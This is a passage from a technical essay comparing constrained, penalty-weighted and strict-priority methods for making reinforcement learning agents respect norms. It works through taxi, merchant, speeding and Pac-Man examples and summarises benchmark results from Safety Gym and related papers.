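For the taxi with a budget of 0.5, the best value of $\mathcal{L}$ at each $\lambda$ is

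$$\max(100 - \lambda,\; 60) + 0.5\lambda.$$

The first term compares stopping on the road with driving at 50 kph, since the other two options never score higher. The expression falls until $\lambda = 40$ and rises afterwards. At 40 it equals 80, which is what the taxi earns by choosing each of the two actions half the time. If the multiplier starts at 0 and $\eta = 10$, the taxi stops illegally every time and exceeds its budget by 0.5, so the multiplier rises by 5 per update and reaches 40 after eight updates. It then moves back and forth around 40 as the taxi switches between stopping and driving on. If $\eta$ shrinks gradually, the swings shrink and the multiplier settles at 40, the same critical weight as before.

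The multiplier would settle at 40 for any budget between 0 and 1, because the budget only determines how often the taxi stops. The highest possible reward with a budget of $d$ is $60 + 40d$, and the multiplier is the slope of that line, so it also shows the designer how much reward is lost per unit of reduction in the budget.

### A limit that people can check

Suppose a city can either set a penalty weight of 45 for illegal stops or limit them to one per thousand pick-ups. Few people could say whether a weight of 45 is strict, because that depends on fares and waiting costs, but anyone with the pick-up records can check the limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) bases its case for constraints mainly on this difference. A stated limit is a claim about the system that is either true or false, so people can check, report and contest it. Raising the limit is a visible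 decision, but lowering a penalty weight, which also relaxes the norm, can look like routine tuning.

A budget also sets the same limit on violations when the task reward changes. If all the taxi's rewards double, a penalty weight of 50 is no longer enough, because stopping scores 150 and lawful driving scores 120. A Lagrangian agent that continues to learn would raise its multiplier to 80 and keep to the same budget.

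Finding a suitable weight by hand can also take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. A search over penalty weights took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of the fixed weights they tried met that target, but the Lagrangian method met it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. Both are classification tasks, in which the system does not influence the data it receives next, so they provide little evidence about how stable the method is in reinforcement learning.

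Ramirez and colleagues also argue that some constrained solutions cannot be reached with any fixed weight. In the earlier taxi example, no weight could select the policy that earned 75 with 0.5 expected violations. A budget of 0.5 does select it if the taxi cannot randomise, but if it can, mixing two other actions earns 80 within the same budget. The argument is therefore weaker in reinforcement learning than in the rest of machine learning.

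Auditors also have to know what the budget limits. The usual formula discounts later violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that breaks a norm with probability 0.01 at every step, forever, has an expected discounted total of 1. A budget of 1 therefore permits an endless series of violations, although it sounds like a limit of one. A public limit would be clearer as a rate or as a count per trip.

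### What an average allows

A taxi that commits one violation every ten days averages 0.1 per day. So does a taxi that commits a hundred violations on one day in a thousand. An ordinary budget treats them as equally good, although the second taxi may be far more dangerous.

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how much safety costs can vary between episodes. On the Car Goal task, an agent trained with a Lagrangian method had an average safety cost of 16.65 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of about 51 or more, and the worst hundredth about 64 or more. The paper's own method adds the remaining budget to the agent's state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. But *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) later tested a version of this method on eight simulated robot tasks at three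 levels of difficulty, and it kept its average cost within the limit in only 25% of cases.

Limiting an average can also make it optimal to randomise, as in the taxi example, but a single budget requires this in at most one state. The linear program has one equation per state and one inequality per budget, and it has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. Each state the agent visits needs at least one action, and so at least one nonzero variable, which leaves room for only one extra action per budget. With $L$ budgets, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes, the optimal policy randomises in up to $L$ states.

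Even one such state can be objectionable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A passenger or a court might reasonably ask why a taxi broke the law on one trip and obeyed it on an identical one. Requiring fixed actions makes finding the best policy NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. However, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the best such policy as the designer wants.

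*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that randomising is unnecessary in continuous problems where neither the starting distribution nor any transition puts positive probability on a single state. Chance variation in the environment can then replace the coin toss. For example, the taxi could stop illegally only when the customer is more than a certain distance from the parking spot, with the distance chosen to use up the budget exactly.

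### Why the multiplier overshoots

Modern agents usually change their policies gradually, and this can make the multiplier unstable. Let $p$ be the taxi's probability of stopping on the road. With a budget of 0.5, the Lagrangian is

$$60 + 40p - \lambda(p - 0.5).$$

While $\lambda$ is below 40, the taxi gains by raising $p$. When $\lambda$ reaches 40, $p$ is at its highest, so the taxi is still over budget and $\lambda$ keeps rising. By the time $p$ has fallen back to 0.5, $\lambda$ is well above 40, so $p$ keeps falling. The two values can circle the solution indefinitely, with the taxi over budget for half of each cycle.

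*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) borrows a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier depends on the accumulated excess over the budget. The paper adds one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier reacts sooner and doesn't build up as far. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate multiplier for each state, which makes oscillation worse unless the algorithm also dampens it.

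Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium. Each task returns a cost separately from the reward, for instance when a robot enters a hazard. The original study found that simple Lagrangian methods performed competitively. Spoor and colleagues examined these methods in 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers to map the trade-off between reward and cost. Then, under two cost limits per task, they compared the best fixed multiplier, the ordinary update and a version of Stooke and colleagues' update.

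No method was consistently the best, even within a single task. In a navigation task with a limit of 10, the ordinary update gave an average cost of 9.06 and a reward of 6.62, while Stooke and colleagues' update gave a cost of 27.47 and a reward of 22.34. When the limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the newer update, without the term for rising costs. Results also varied so much between runs that a method within the limit on average could still produce an agent that exceeded it. A designer may therefore have to set a stricter limit in the training code than the one the public agreed to.

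Tomilin and colleagues used a limit of 25 for all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. They counted how often each method kept its average cost below the limit, and how often it earned the most reward of the methods that did. Some of their results were:

| Method | How it treats costs | Within the limit | Most reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores them | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | subtracts them at a fixed weight | 50% | 1 |
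| PPOLag | ordinary multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Stooke and colleagues' multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | limits each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while costs are too high | 71% | 8 |

PPOLag's learned multiplier was much more reliable than PPOCost's fixed weight, although the comparison is a little unfair because PPOCost doesn't target a cost of 25. But PPOLag earned low rewards. Its costs followed the limit when Tomilin and colleagues changed it from 25 to 15 or 35. Lowering the limit to 15 reduced rewards much more than raising it to 35 increased them.

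The limit applies to the final policy, so agents can exceed it while learning. When a humanoid robot had to stay below a speed limit, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all broke the cost limit during training but were within it at the end. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself. Skalse and colleagues' strict-priority algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning either, so this isn't a reason to prefer strict priority. A filter can help with either a budget or strict priority. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training while matching or exceeding the performance of constrained methods.

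### Zero budgets and impossible budgets

Let $J_c^*$ be the lowest expected number of violations that any policy can achieve. Strict priority amounts to setting the budget at exactly $J_c^*$.

When some policy avoids violations altogether, a budget of zero and strict priority both select the most rewarding violation-free policy. A zero budget also rules out rare bad episodes, because violation counts are never negative and can average zero only if violations have no chance of occurring. However, the budget does not constrain what the agent does in states that are impossible under its model, whereas an agent that ranks actions by $Q_V$ in every state would still try to minimise violations there.

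If violations are unavoidable, no policy can meet a budget of zero. A budget above zero can also be too small. Suppose road works leave the taxi with at least 0.2 expected violations whatever it does, and its budget is 0.1. No policy can meet this budget, so the multiplier rises by at least $0.1\eta$ at every update. The growing penalty may still push the taxi towards the policy with the fewest violations, but the designer cannot easily tell whether the budget is impossible to meet or the taxi is learning slowly. Strict priority, by contrast, selects the best policy with 0.2 expected violations.

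*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that positive budgets suit limited resources, such as a robot's battery, but not collisions, none of which are acceptable. However, most constrained algorithms work poorly with a budget of zero. The multiplier can then never fall, because violations are never below zero, so if it starts too high, the agent stays too cautious.

Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al., 2017) has a different problem. At each update, it selects the most rewarding policy near the current one that meets the budget. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it ignores reward and reduces violations as fast as it can. Suppose a taxi can earn money only in a street where it sometimes parks illegally. It could learn to park lawfully there, but it can also reduce violations by avoiding the street. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small problem of this kind that the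 agent never becomes more likely to enter the rewarding state than it was at the start.

Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction, such as 75%, of the largest possible reduction in violations, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. They prove that, in finite problems, the idealised version converges to the lowest achievable number of violations, even if that number is above zero, and then to the highest reward among policies that achieve it. The method therefore finds the policy that is optimal under a strict priority ordering, although it comes from research on budgets.

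They compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting the other methods' cost limit to zero. The table below shows some of the results for Car Goal, in which a simulated car must reach goals without touching hazards. The reward column counts any episode with a violation as 0.

| Method | Episodes without violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues' method | 66% | 1.4 |
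| PPO with a multiplier | 45% | 1.2 |
| FOCOPS | 27% | 1.6 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 82% | −0.73 |

None of these agents came close to the target of zero violations, and the safest of the four failed at its task. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when such an agent is in use. They also raised the violation limit for the other methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, this made the agents much less safe without earning much more reward, so a generous budget can permit violations that bring almost no benefit.

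### Lexicographic and constrained algorithms compared

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their lexicographic algorithms directly with three constrained ones. LDQN chooses actions by comparing Q-values, while LA2C and LPPO are policy gradient methods. Of the constrained algorithms, RCPO learns a Lagrange multiplier, AproPO aims to keep both average reward and average cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost. Each algorithm had ten training runs in each environment, with these targets:

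| | CartSafe | GridNav | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO: average cost at most | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| AproPO: average reward | 90 to 350 | 90 to 100 | 9 to 10 |
| AproPO: average cost | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| VaR_AC: with 95% probability, cost below | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In CartSafe, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, followed by RCPO and AproPO, while LA2C and LPPO reduced costs further but earned less. LDQN aims to give safety strict priority over reward, but it did not always achieve this. It sometimes left the safe region, even though the agent can earn high rewards while staying inside it.

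GridNav is a large grid with a goal and unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most reward. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward. LDQN was the safest but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. Strict priority for safety may require staying there, since any route past unsafe squares carries some risk.

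In Intersection, a car earns a reward of 10 for crossing dense traffic to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 per collision. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions better than an agent acting at random. LA2C and RCPO still learned to reach the destination more often than the others. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic algorithms move on to the second objective when the first is too difficult. A real car would be safer if it stopped and called for help.

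The lexicographic algorithms did well overall, but the comparison doesn't show that strict priority is the better rule. The constrained algorithms were allowed some cost that the lexicographic ones had to avoid, so the two groups were solving different problems. Skalse and colleagues also tested only one set of limits per environment, and Spoor and colleagues later found that changing the limit can change which method performs best.

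## Can a finite penalty do the work of a strict priority?

A finite penalty can lead to the same choices as a strict priority. A large enough reward would outweigh any finite penalty, but an agent in a particular environment can earn only so much by breaking a norm. For the taxi, every penalty weight above 40 led to the same choice as strict priority. Many other problems also have such a weight, though it may be very large. In some problems, no weight is large enough.

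### Why finite problems have a sufficient weight

Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always starts in the same state. Then there are finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that take one fixed action in each state. Strict priority selects the policy $\pi^*$ with the fewest expected violations and, if several tie, the one with the most reward. Let $\rho$ be any other deterministic policy.

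If $\rho$ has as few violations as $\pi^*$, both pay the same penalty and $\rho$ earns no more reward, so $\rho$ cannot score higher at any weight. If $\rho$ has more violations, $\pi^*$ scores higher when

$$J_r(\pi^*) - w\,J_c(\pi^*) \;>\; J_r(\rho) - w\,J_c(\rho),$$

which rearranges to

$$w > \frac{J_r(\rho) - J_r(\pi^*)}{J_c(\rho) - J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the right-hand side is a finite number. Since there are finitely many policies, one of these numbers is the largest, and any positive weight above it makes $\pi^*$ beat every policy with more violations. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate this threshold. Randomising doesn't change the result, because the score of a mixture of policies is an average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best of them.

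The proof holds even if some violations are unavoidable, but it depends on the fixed start. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* calculates the merchant's weights for a start at home. If something moved the merchant to a square it never visits under its policy, those weights might be too small there.

The agent must also discount reward and violations at the same rate. Alcaraz's advice to leave violations undiscounted can break this condition. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a result by Pitis and colleagues that the best policy for an agent that adds up rewards with different discount factors may have to treat the same state differently at different times. A proof that compares only fixed policies doesn't cover that case.

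A designer can easily find a sufficient weight if nothing is random and there is no discounting. Every run then contains a whole number of violations, so $\rho$ has at least one more than $\pi^*$, and any weight above the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward is enough. For example, a weight of 2,001 is enough in a game with scores between −500 and 1,500. With randomness or discounting, a weight chosen this way may be too small, because two policies can differ by a small fraction of a violation.

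### Several norms in strict order

Sherali and Soyster proved a more general result in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), which covers any number of ranked objectives. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, restate it as follows. Let $x_0$ be the least important objective and $x_k$ the most important. Then there is a number $b_0$ such that for every $b \ge b_0$, the lexicographically best option is also the one that maximises

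$$x_0 + b\,x_1 + b^2 x_2 + \dots + b^k x_k.$$

Penalties can rank norms the way decimal notation ranks digits. Suppose an agent can break each of three norms at most nine times, and the designer sets penalties of 100, 10 and 1, with the highest for the most important norm. Breaking the top norm once incurs a penalty of 100, while breaking each of the other two nine times incurs a total of only 99, so the lesser violations can never outweigh a single violation of the top norm.

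The general proof needs two numbers. Let $D$ be the most by which any objective can vary, and let $\delta$ be the smallest nonzero difference between two options on any objective. Suppose one option first beats another on objective $x_m$. It gains at least $b^m\delta$ there and can lose at most

$$D\,(1 + b + \dots + b^{m-1}) = D\,\frac{b^m - 1}{b - 1}$$

on everything below. The gain is larger whenever $b \ge 1 + D/\delta$. In the decimal example, $D = 9$ and $\delta = 1$, which gives $b = 10$.

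The result holds for any finite set of options, because such a set always has a smallest nonzero difference. It also holds for linear objectives on a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, because a polytope has finitely many corners and at least one of them is always a best point. Altman's linear program for constrained problems has this form, so the result still holds when the agent may randomise. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's version assumes only that a lexicographically best option exists, which is not enough in general.

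These weights also grow quickly. With $b = 10$ and ten norms, the top norm's weight is a billion times the bottom one's. Weights this large are sufficient but rarely necessary. For example, a small weight was enough for the merchant's top-ranked deadline.

### When every finite weight fails

Suppose a driver can exceed the speed limit by any amount $x$ between 0 and 1, in some unit, and earns a reward of $x$ for the time saved. The detector returns a violation of size $x^2$, so that it treats serious speeding much more harshly than slight speeding. The weighted score is

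$$x - w x^2,$$

and for any weight of at least 0.5 it is highest at $x = 1/(2w)$. With a weight of 100, the driver exceeds the limit by 0.005. With a weight of 10,000, the excess is 0.00005. It never reaches zero, although strict priority would select zero at once. The reward per unit of violation is $x/x^2 = 1/x$, which has no upper limit as $x$ shrinks, so the largest ratio that the finite proof relied on does not exist.

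If the driver could choose speeds only in steps of 0.1, the smallest violation would be 0.01 and would earn a reward of 0.1, so any weight above 10 would prevent it. With steps of 0.001, the weight would have to exceed 1,000. The finite theorem holds in both cases, but the required weight depends on how finely the designer divides the speeds.

If the detector returned $x$ instead of $x^2$, or a full violation for any excess, every weight above 1 would keep the driver within the limit. Designers who want a weighted penalty to act like a strict priority should therefore avoid signals that are very flat near zero. A tiny remaining excess may not matter much for speeding, but it matters more for a norm with a sharp boundary, such as a ban on entering private land.

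Rare violations cause a different difficulty. Suppose an action earns 10 extra reward and breaks a norm with probability 0.001. The agent gains $10 - 0.001w$ on average by taking it, so the weight $w$ must exceed 10,000 to deter it. If the probability were one in a million, the weight would have to exceed 10 million. Some finite weight is sufficient for any given nonzero probability, but no single weight is sufficient for all of them.

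Such weights also make learning harder. An agent that tries the action 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing a violation, and would then learn no penalty for it. If it does see one, a single update with a weight of 10,001 and a learning rate of 0.05 lowers the action's estimated score by about 500, while the reward at stake is only 10.

Strict priority doesn't solve this problem, since an agent can't rank actions by a violation it has never seen. In practice, a nominally strict agent can also be less strict than one with a large finite penalty, because the learning algorithm of Skalse and colleagues ignores differences smaller than its tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would treat a risk of 0.001 as equal to no risk and take the action for the extra 10 reward. An agent with accurate Q-values and a weight of 10,001 would not take it.

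### How delay raises the required penalty

A real car has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so it has infinitely many policies and the finite proof does not apply. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty can still be enough. In its setting, an agent must never enter certain failure states, such as a crash. Other states are doomed, meaning that the agent has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, like a car too close to a wall to brake in time. The proof assumes that nothing is random, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent in a doomed state fails within $T$ steps, whatever it does.

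The last assumption rules out cases like the speeding example. Once an agent enters a doomed state, it must pay at least $\gamma^T$ times the penalty, so it cannot make the cost arbitrarily small compared with what it gains. In discrete time, any penalty above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

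is sufficient. $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in a doomed state. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any step that leads to a doomed or failed state, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest for any step that keeps the agent safe. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest discounted total that an agent can expect from a safe state if it acts as well as possible without ever failing. With a penalty above $p^*$, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much as any policy that does.

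Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $V_{\min}$ is 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If failure comes within 10 steps, a penalty of 23 is enough. If it can take 50 steps, the formula gives about 2,147, because by then discounting has reduced the penalty to half a percent of its original size. In general, the formula gives only an upper bound on the penalty needed, but the penalty needed does grow as failure takes longer. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that can drive off a shelf, where the continuous-time version of the bound is exact. With their settings, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five.

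They therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two linked failures. For the merchant's deadline, that would mean applying the penalty as soon as the merchant can no longer reach the market in time, instead of at sunset. The detector would then need the journey time, which a violation specification doesn't include.

The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They kept the failure conditions and the discount factor of 0.6 fixed and changed only the reward:

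| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | any positive penalty |
| 1 near the target position, whatever the speed | 111 |
| −1 for high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the second reward, the satellite can collect points while passing through the target area too fast to avoid failure later. With the third, staying safe can mean giving up a lot of reward. A crash is equally serious in all three cases, so the penalty needed cannot measure how serious a crash is.

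Two of the main theorem's assumptions fit norms poorly. The first is that failure ends the run, whereas a taxi can keep driving after it parks illegally. Massiani and colleagues note that the result still holds if the run continues, but the threshold is higher. The second is that there are no random disturbances, though they expect the result to extend to these if the agent can avoid failure whatever happens. If every policy carries some risk, they suggest limiting the risk instead.

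They show, however, that a fixed penalty cannot enforce such a limit by itself. At a weight of 40, the taxi with a budget of 0.5 violations scores 60 however often it stops illegally, so always stopping is as optimal as stopping half the time. At any other weight, the optimal policy is either always to stop illegally or never to do so. In many problems, therefore, a finite penalty can replace a strict priority but not a positive budget.

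### The best policy and the order of the rest

Skalse and Abate appear to contradict these results. They prove that, outside a few degenerate cases, no scalar, Markovian reward function can express a strict priority between two objectives. Such a function gives a single number that depends only on the current state and action.

The results do not contradict each other, because they use "express" in different senses. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the strict priority does, while the earlier proofs require only that the same policy come first. Skalse and Abate agree that this weaker requirement is easy to meet. For any policy that takes one fixed action per state, a designer can assign a reward of 0 to those actions and −1 to all others, though the designer must already know the policy to do this.

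In the taxi example, a finite penalty can misorder the policies ranked below the best one. One policy always drives at 30 kph, which earns 40 and breaks no norms. Another drives at 50 kph but stops illegally on 1% of pick-ups, which earns 60.4 with 0.01 expected violations. Under strict priority, the slow policy ranks higher. With a weight of 1,040, the second policy scores $60.4 - 10.4 = 50$ and ranks above it. A weight of 10,040 would correct this, but then a policy that stops illegally on 0.1% of pick-ups would score $60.04 - 10.04 = 50$ and also rank above the slow policy. For every weight, a low enough violation rate reverses the order. Driving lawfully at 50 kph still scores highest at both weights.

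The theorem covers every scalar reward on the same states and actions, so a different formula wouldn't help. Skalse and Abate first prove that if any such reward reproduces the order, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too, because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. They compare this to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They then show that no weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority. By the same argument, no scalar reward can reproduce a ranking based on a budget, where policies over the limit are ranked by safety and the others by reward.

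Skalse and Abate chose the stronger requirement because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. If training stops early, the agent's behaviour depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies. This is a good reason to doubt that a weight large enough in theory will always be large enough in practice. It doesn't show that strict-priority algorithms will do better, since they may also stop at a policy well below the best.

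### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Neufeld seems to avoid this difficulty in the 2022 paper by proving that the size of the penalty is "irrelevant". In the proof, the detector returns $p$ for each violation in one version of a problem and $q$ in another, where both are negative. Every policy's violation value in the first version is then $p/q$ times its value in the second. Since $p/q$ is positive, the same policies have the best violation value in both versions.

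The theorem is correct, but it concerns only which policies minimise violations. An agent with an exact strict priority needs nothing more, because it compares violation values only with each other. An agent with a weighted penalty adds violation values to reward, so its behaviour depends on the product of penalty and weight. For the taxi, a penalty of −1 with a weight of 1 doesn't deter illegal stopping. Neufeld can ignore the size of the penalty only because some sufficient weight exists for each size, and the designer still has to find that weight.

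The penalty's size also matters for approximate versions of strict priority. If the detector returns −5 per violation, a tolerance of 0.1 in the violation value allows only 0.02 violations. The theorem also assumes the same penalty for every violation. If a designer doubled the penalty for only one norm, a different policy might have the best total.

### The 2022 Pac-Man experiment

After this proof, Neufeld set the penalty to −1 and compared the two rules in a small version of Pac-Man. The grid was five squares by three, with 11 food pellets. A single ghost started in the corner opposite a power pellet and moved at random. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each time step subtracted 1. After eating the power pellet, Pac-Man could earn another 200 points by eating the frightened ghost, but the duty of benevolence forbade this.

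Neufeld trained three agents for 9,000 games each and tested them over 1,000. One used ordinary Q-learning without norms, one a weighted penalty, and one thresholded lexicographic Q-learning with a threshold of 0. Neufeld also tested each agent with the normative supervisor removing forbidden moves during play:

| Agent | Supervisor | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
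| Q-learning | no | 0.851 | 441.71 | 68.5% |
| Weighted penalty | no | 0.142 | 433.74 | 82.0% |
| Strict priority | no | 0.142 | 433.74 | 82.0% |
| Q-learning | yes | 0 | 25.22 | 46.6% |
| Weighted penalty | yes | 0.001 | 448.23 | 86.3% |
| Strict priority | yes | 0.001 | 448.23 | 86.3% |

The weighted and strict agents had learned the same policy, as the finite theorem predicts for a sufficient weight, so their results are identical in every column. Each still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, about a sixth as many as the agent without norms.

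The supervised tests show that nearly all of these violations were avoidable. When the supervisor blocked forbidden moves, each of the two agents ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. Both cases were accidents in which Pac-Man collided with a ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

Both agents also won more games and scored higher with the supervisor than without it. Their unsupervised policy was therefore worse on both reward and violations, and neither rule would select such a policy if the agent's Q-values were accurate. The likely cause is incomplete learning, perhaps in positions the agents had rarely met. The experiment shows that the two rules can lead to the same behaviour, but not that either led to the best policy.

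The two rules produced different behavior in Neufeld's larger maze, which had two ghosts. The agents there estimated Q-values from a few features of the game, such as the number of ghosts nearby, instead of storing one for every state. After 300 training games, the weighted agent won 91.9% of its test games, scored 1,228.40 on average and ate 0.034 ghosts per game. The strict agent stayed on its starting square, where it could not break the norm.

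A large enough penalty weight would have had the same effect as a strict priority. Standing still earns no points, while playing earns at least 1,228 and incurs 0.034 violations. Ignoring discounting, the weight would have to exceed about 36,000 for standing still to score higher than playing this way.

### What would settle the question for large learned policies

The proofs compare exact values, but large agents estimate them with neural networks. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so a heavy penalty that lowers its estimates for doomed states can also lower them for safe states nearby. The agent might then avoid lawful actions that resemble forbidden ones. Massiani and colleagues call it an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safe and optimal behaviour when a network estimates the values. They also warn that very large penalties can hinder exploration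 and make the calculations unstable, so the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best.

Under the finite theory, violations and reward should both fall as the weight rises, then level off. Neufeld and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained neural networks in a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 squares, with penalties between 50 and 5,000 for eating a ghost. They selected a penalty of 1,637. New agents trained with that penalty and a deep version of Q-learning ate 0.0089 ghosts per game, compared with 3.71 for agents without norms.

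Violations would also level off if learning errors caused the ones that remained, so levelling off doesn't prove that the agents matched a strict priority. A better test would train weighted and strict agents with the same network, violation signal and amount of practice, in a game whose lowest possible number of violations is known. Adding a supervisor after training, as Neufeld did in 2022, would show how many of the remaining violations were avoidable.

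The researchers would also have to vary how rare the violations are, to see whether the required weight grows in inverse proportion to their probability and whether the networks can still learn with it. This would take many test games, because even 10,000 games without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.0003 per game. At that rate, the weight would have to exceed 33,000 to deter an action that earns 10 extra reward.

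## What to do when violations are unavoidable or always possible

The three rules are easiest to judge when an agent can do its job without breaking a norm. Sometimes every available action breaks one, so the agent has to choose among violations. In other cases, the agent can eliminate the risk of a violation only by giving up its task.

### A merchant who cannot avoid danger

Neufeld uses the term *normative deadlock* for a state in which every action breaks a norm. The travelling merchant reaches one when its only road leads through a dangerous area, which it ought to avoid. If bandits attack it there, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to negotiate, which it can do by unloading its goods. It can also fight and keep the goods, or try to escape.

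Neufeld first trained the merchant with a yes-or-no signal, which returned −1 for any step that broke a norm, however many norms it broke. Because the merchant is already in the dangerous area, it gets −1 whether it fights or unloads. The two actions have the same $Q_V$, so a strict priority ordering selects the one with the higher reward, which is fighting. The trained merchant avoided a second dangerous area that it could go around, but it fought the bandits in the first. A larger penalty would not have helped, because it would have applied to both actions.

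Solving the problem by making negotiation an exception, so that a merchant may enter a dangerous area provided it negotiates there, would change the meaning of the norms. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain why with the example of a holiday cottage that must not have a fence, or, if it has one, must have a white one. A white fence is better than a fence of another colour, but it is still undesirable. The rule "there may be a fence if it is white" omits that a white fence is undesirable. Under the corresponding rule for the merchant, passing through the second area and unloading there would break no norm, so the merchant would have no duty to go around it.

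### Counting violations

Neufeld's 2024 detector already lists every obligation that the agent fails to fulfil at a step. *Violation counting* uses the length of that list, $VC(s,a) = |\mathit{viol}(s,a)|$, as well as the yes-or-no signal:

| Action under attack | Unfulfilled obligations | Yes-or-no signal | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | stay out of danger, negotiate | −1 | 2 |
| Unload | stay out of danger | −1 | 1 |

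Both numbers come from the same run of the theorem prover, so counting takes no extra computation. The agent then chooses in three steps:

$$A_1 = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q_V(s,a), \qquad A_2 = \arg\min_{a \in A_1} VC(s,a), \qquad \text{choose } a \in \arg\max_{a \in A_2} Q_R(s,a).$$

The method first keeps the actions with the best long-run violation value, then narrows these to the ones that break the fewest norms at the current step, and uses reward only to choose among those that remain. Fighting and unloading both pass the first test, but fighting fails the second. The merchant that Neufeld trained this way unloaded its goods in the first area and avoided the second area. It did the same under the calculated weights of the ordered restraining bolts.

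The count also helps find faults after training, when the prover no longer runs. Neufeld suggests restarting the prover whenever the agent takes an action with a count above zero. The prover would then list the violations for every action the agent could have taken in that state, so an investigator could see whether a better action was available.

### One violation now or two later

The order of the first two steps matters because an agent that looked at the count first would always take the action that breaks the fewest norms now, even if that led to more violations later. The normative supervisor has this weakness.

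Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas, the first of which the merchant could not avoid. The merchant could then enter a second area and reach the market without further violations, or go around it and have to pass through the other two. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area, and it unloaded its goods each time it was in danger. A filter that checked only the next step would have kept it out of the second area and caused an extra violation.

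This result depends on the discount factor. Suppose the two later areas are 5 and 10 steps further away than the second one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they count as $0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85$ violations, compared with 1 for the second area, so entering the second area is better. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they count as $0.59 + 0.35 = 0.94$, so the merchant would go around the second area and end up in both of the others. Alcaraz's advice not to discount violations in tasks that end would prevent this.

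Neufeld proves that the rule minimises the expected discounted "non-compliance count", which its first step measures as the number of time steps on which the agent breaks at least one norm. A time step with three violations counts the same as a time step with one, so, ignoring discounting, an agent would prefer a route with one triple violation to a route with two time steps of one violation each. The merchant would fight again for the same reason if unloading took two time steps and fighting took one, because unloading would then mean an extra time step in the dangerous area. The count that follows the first step could not correct this, because that step would already have ruled out unloading.

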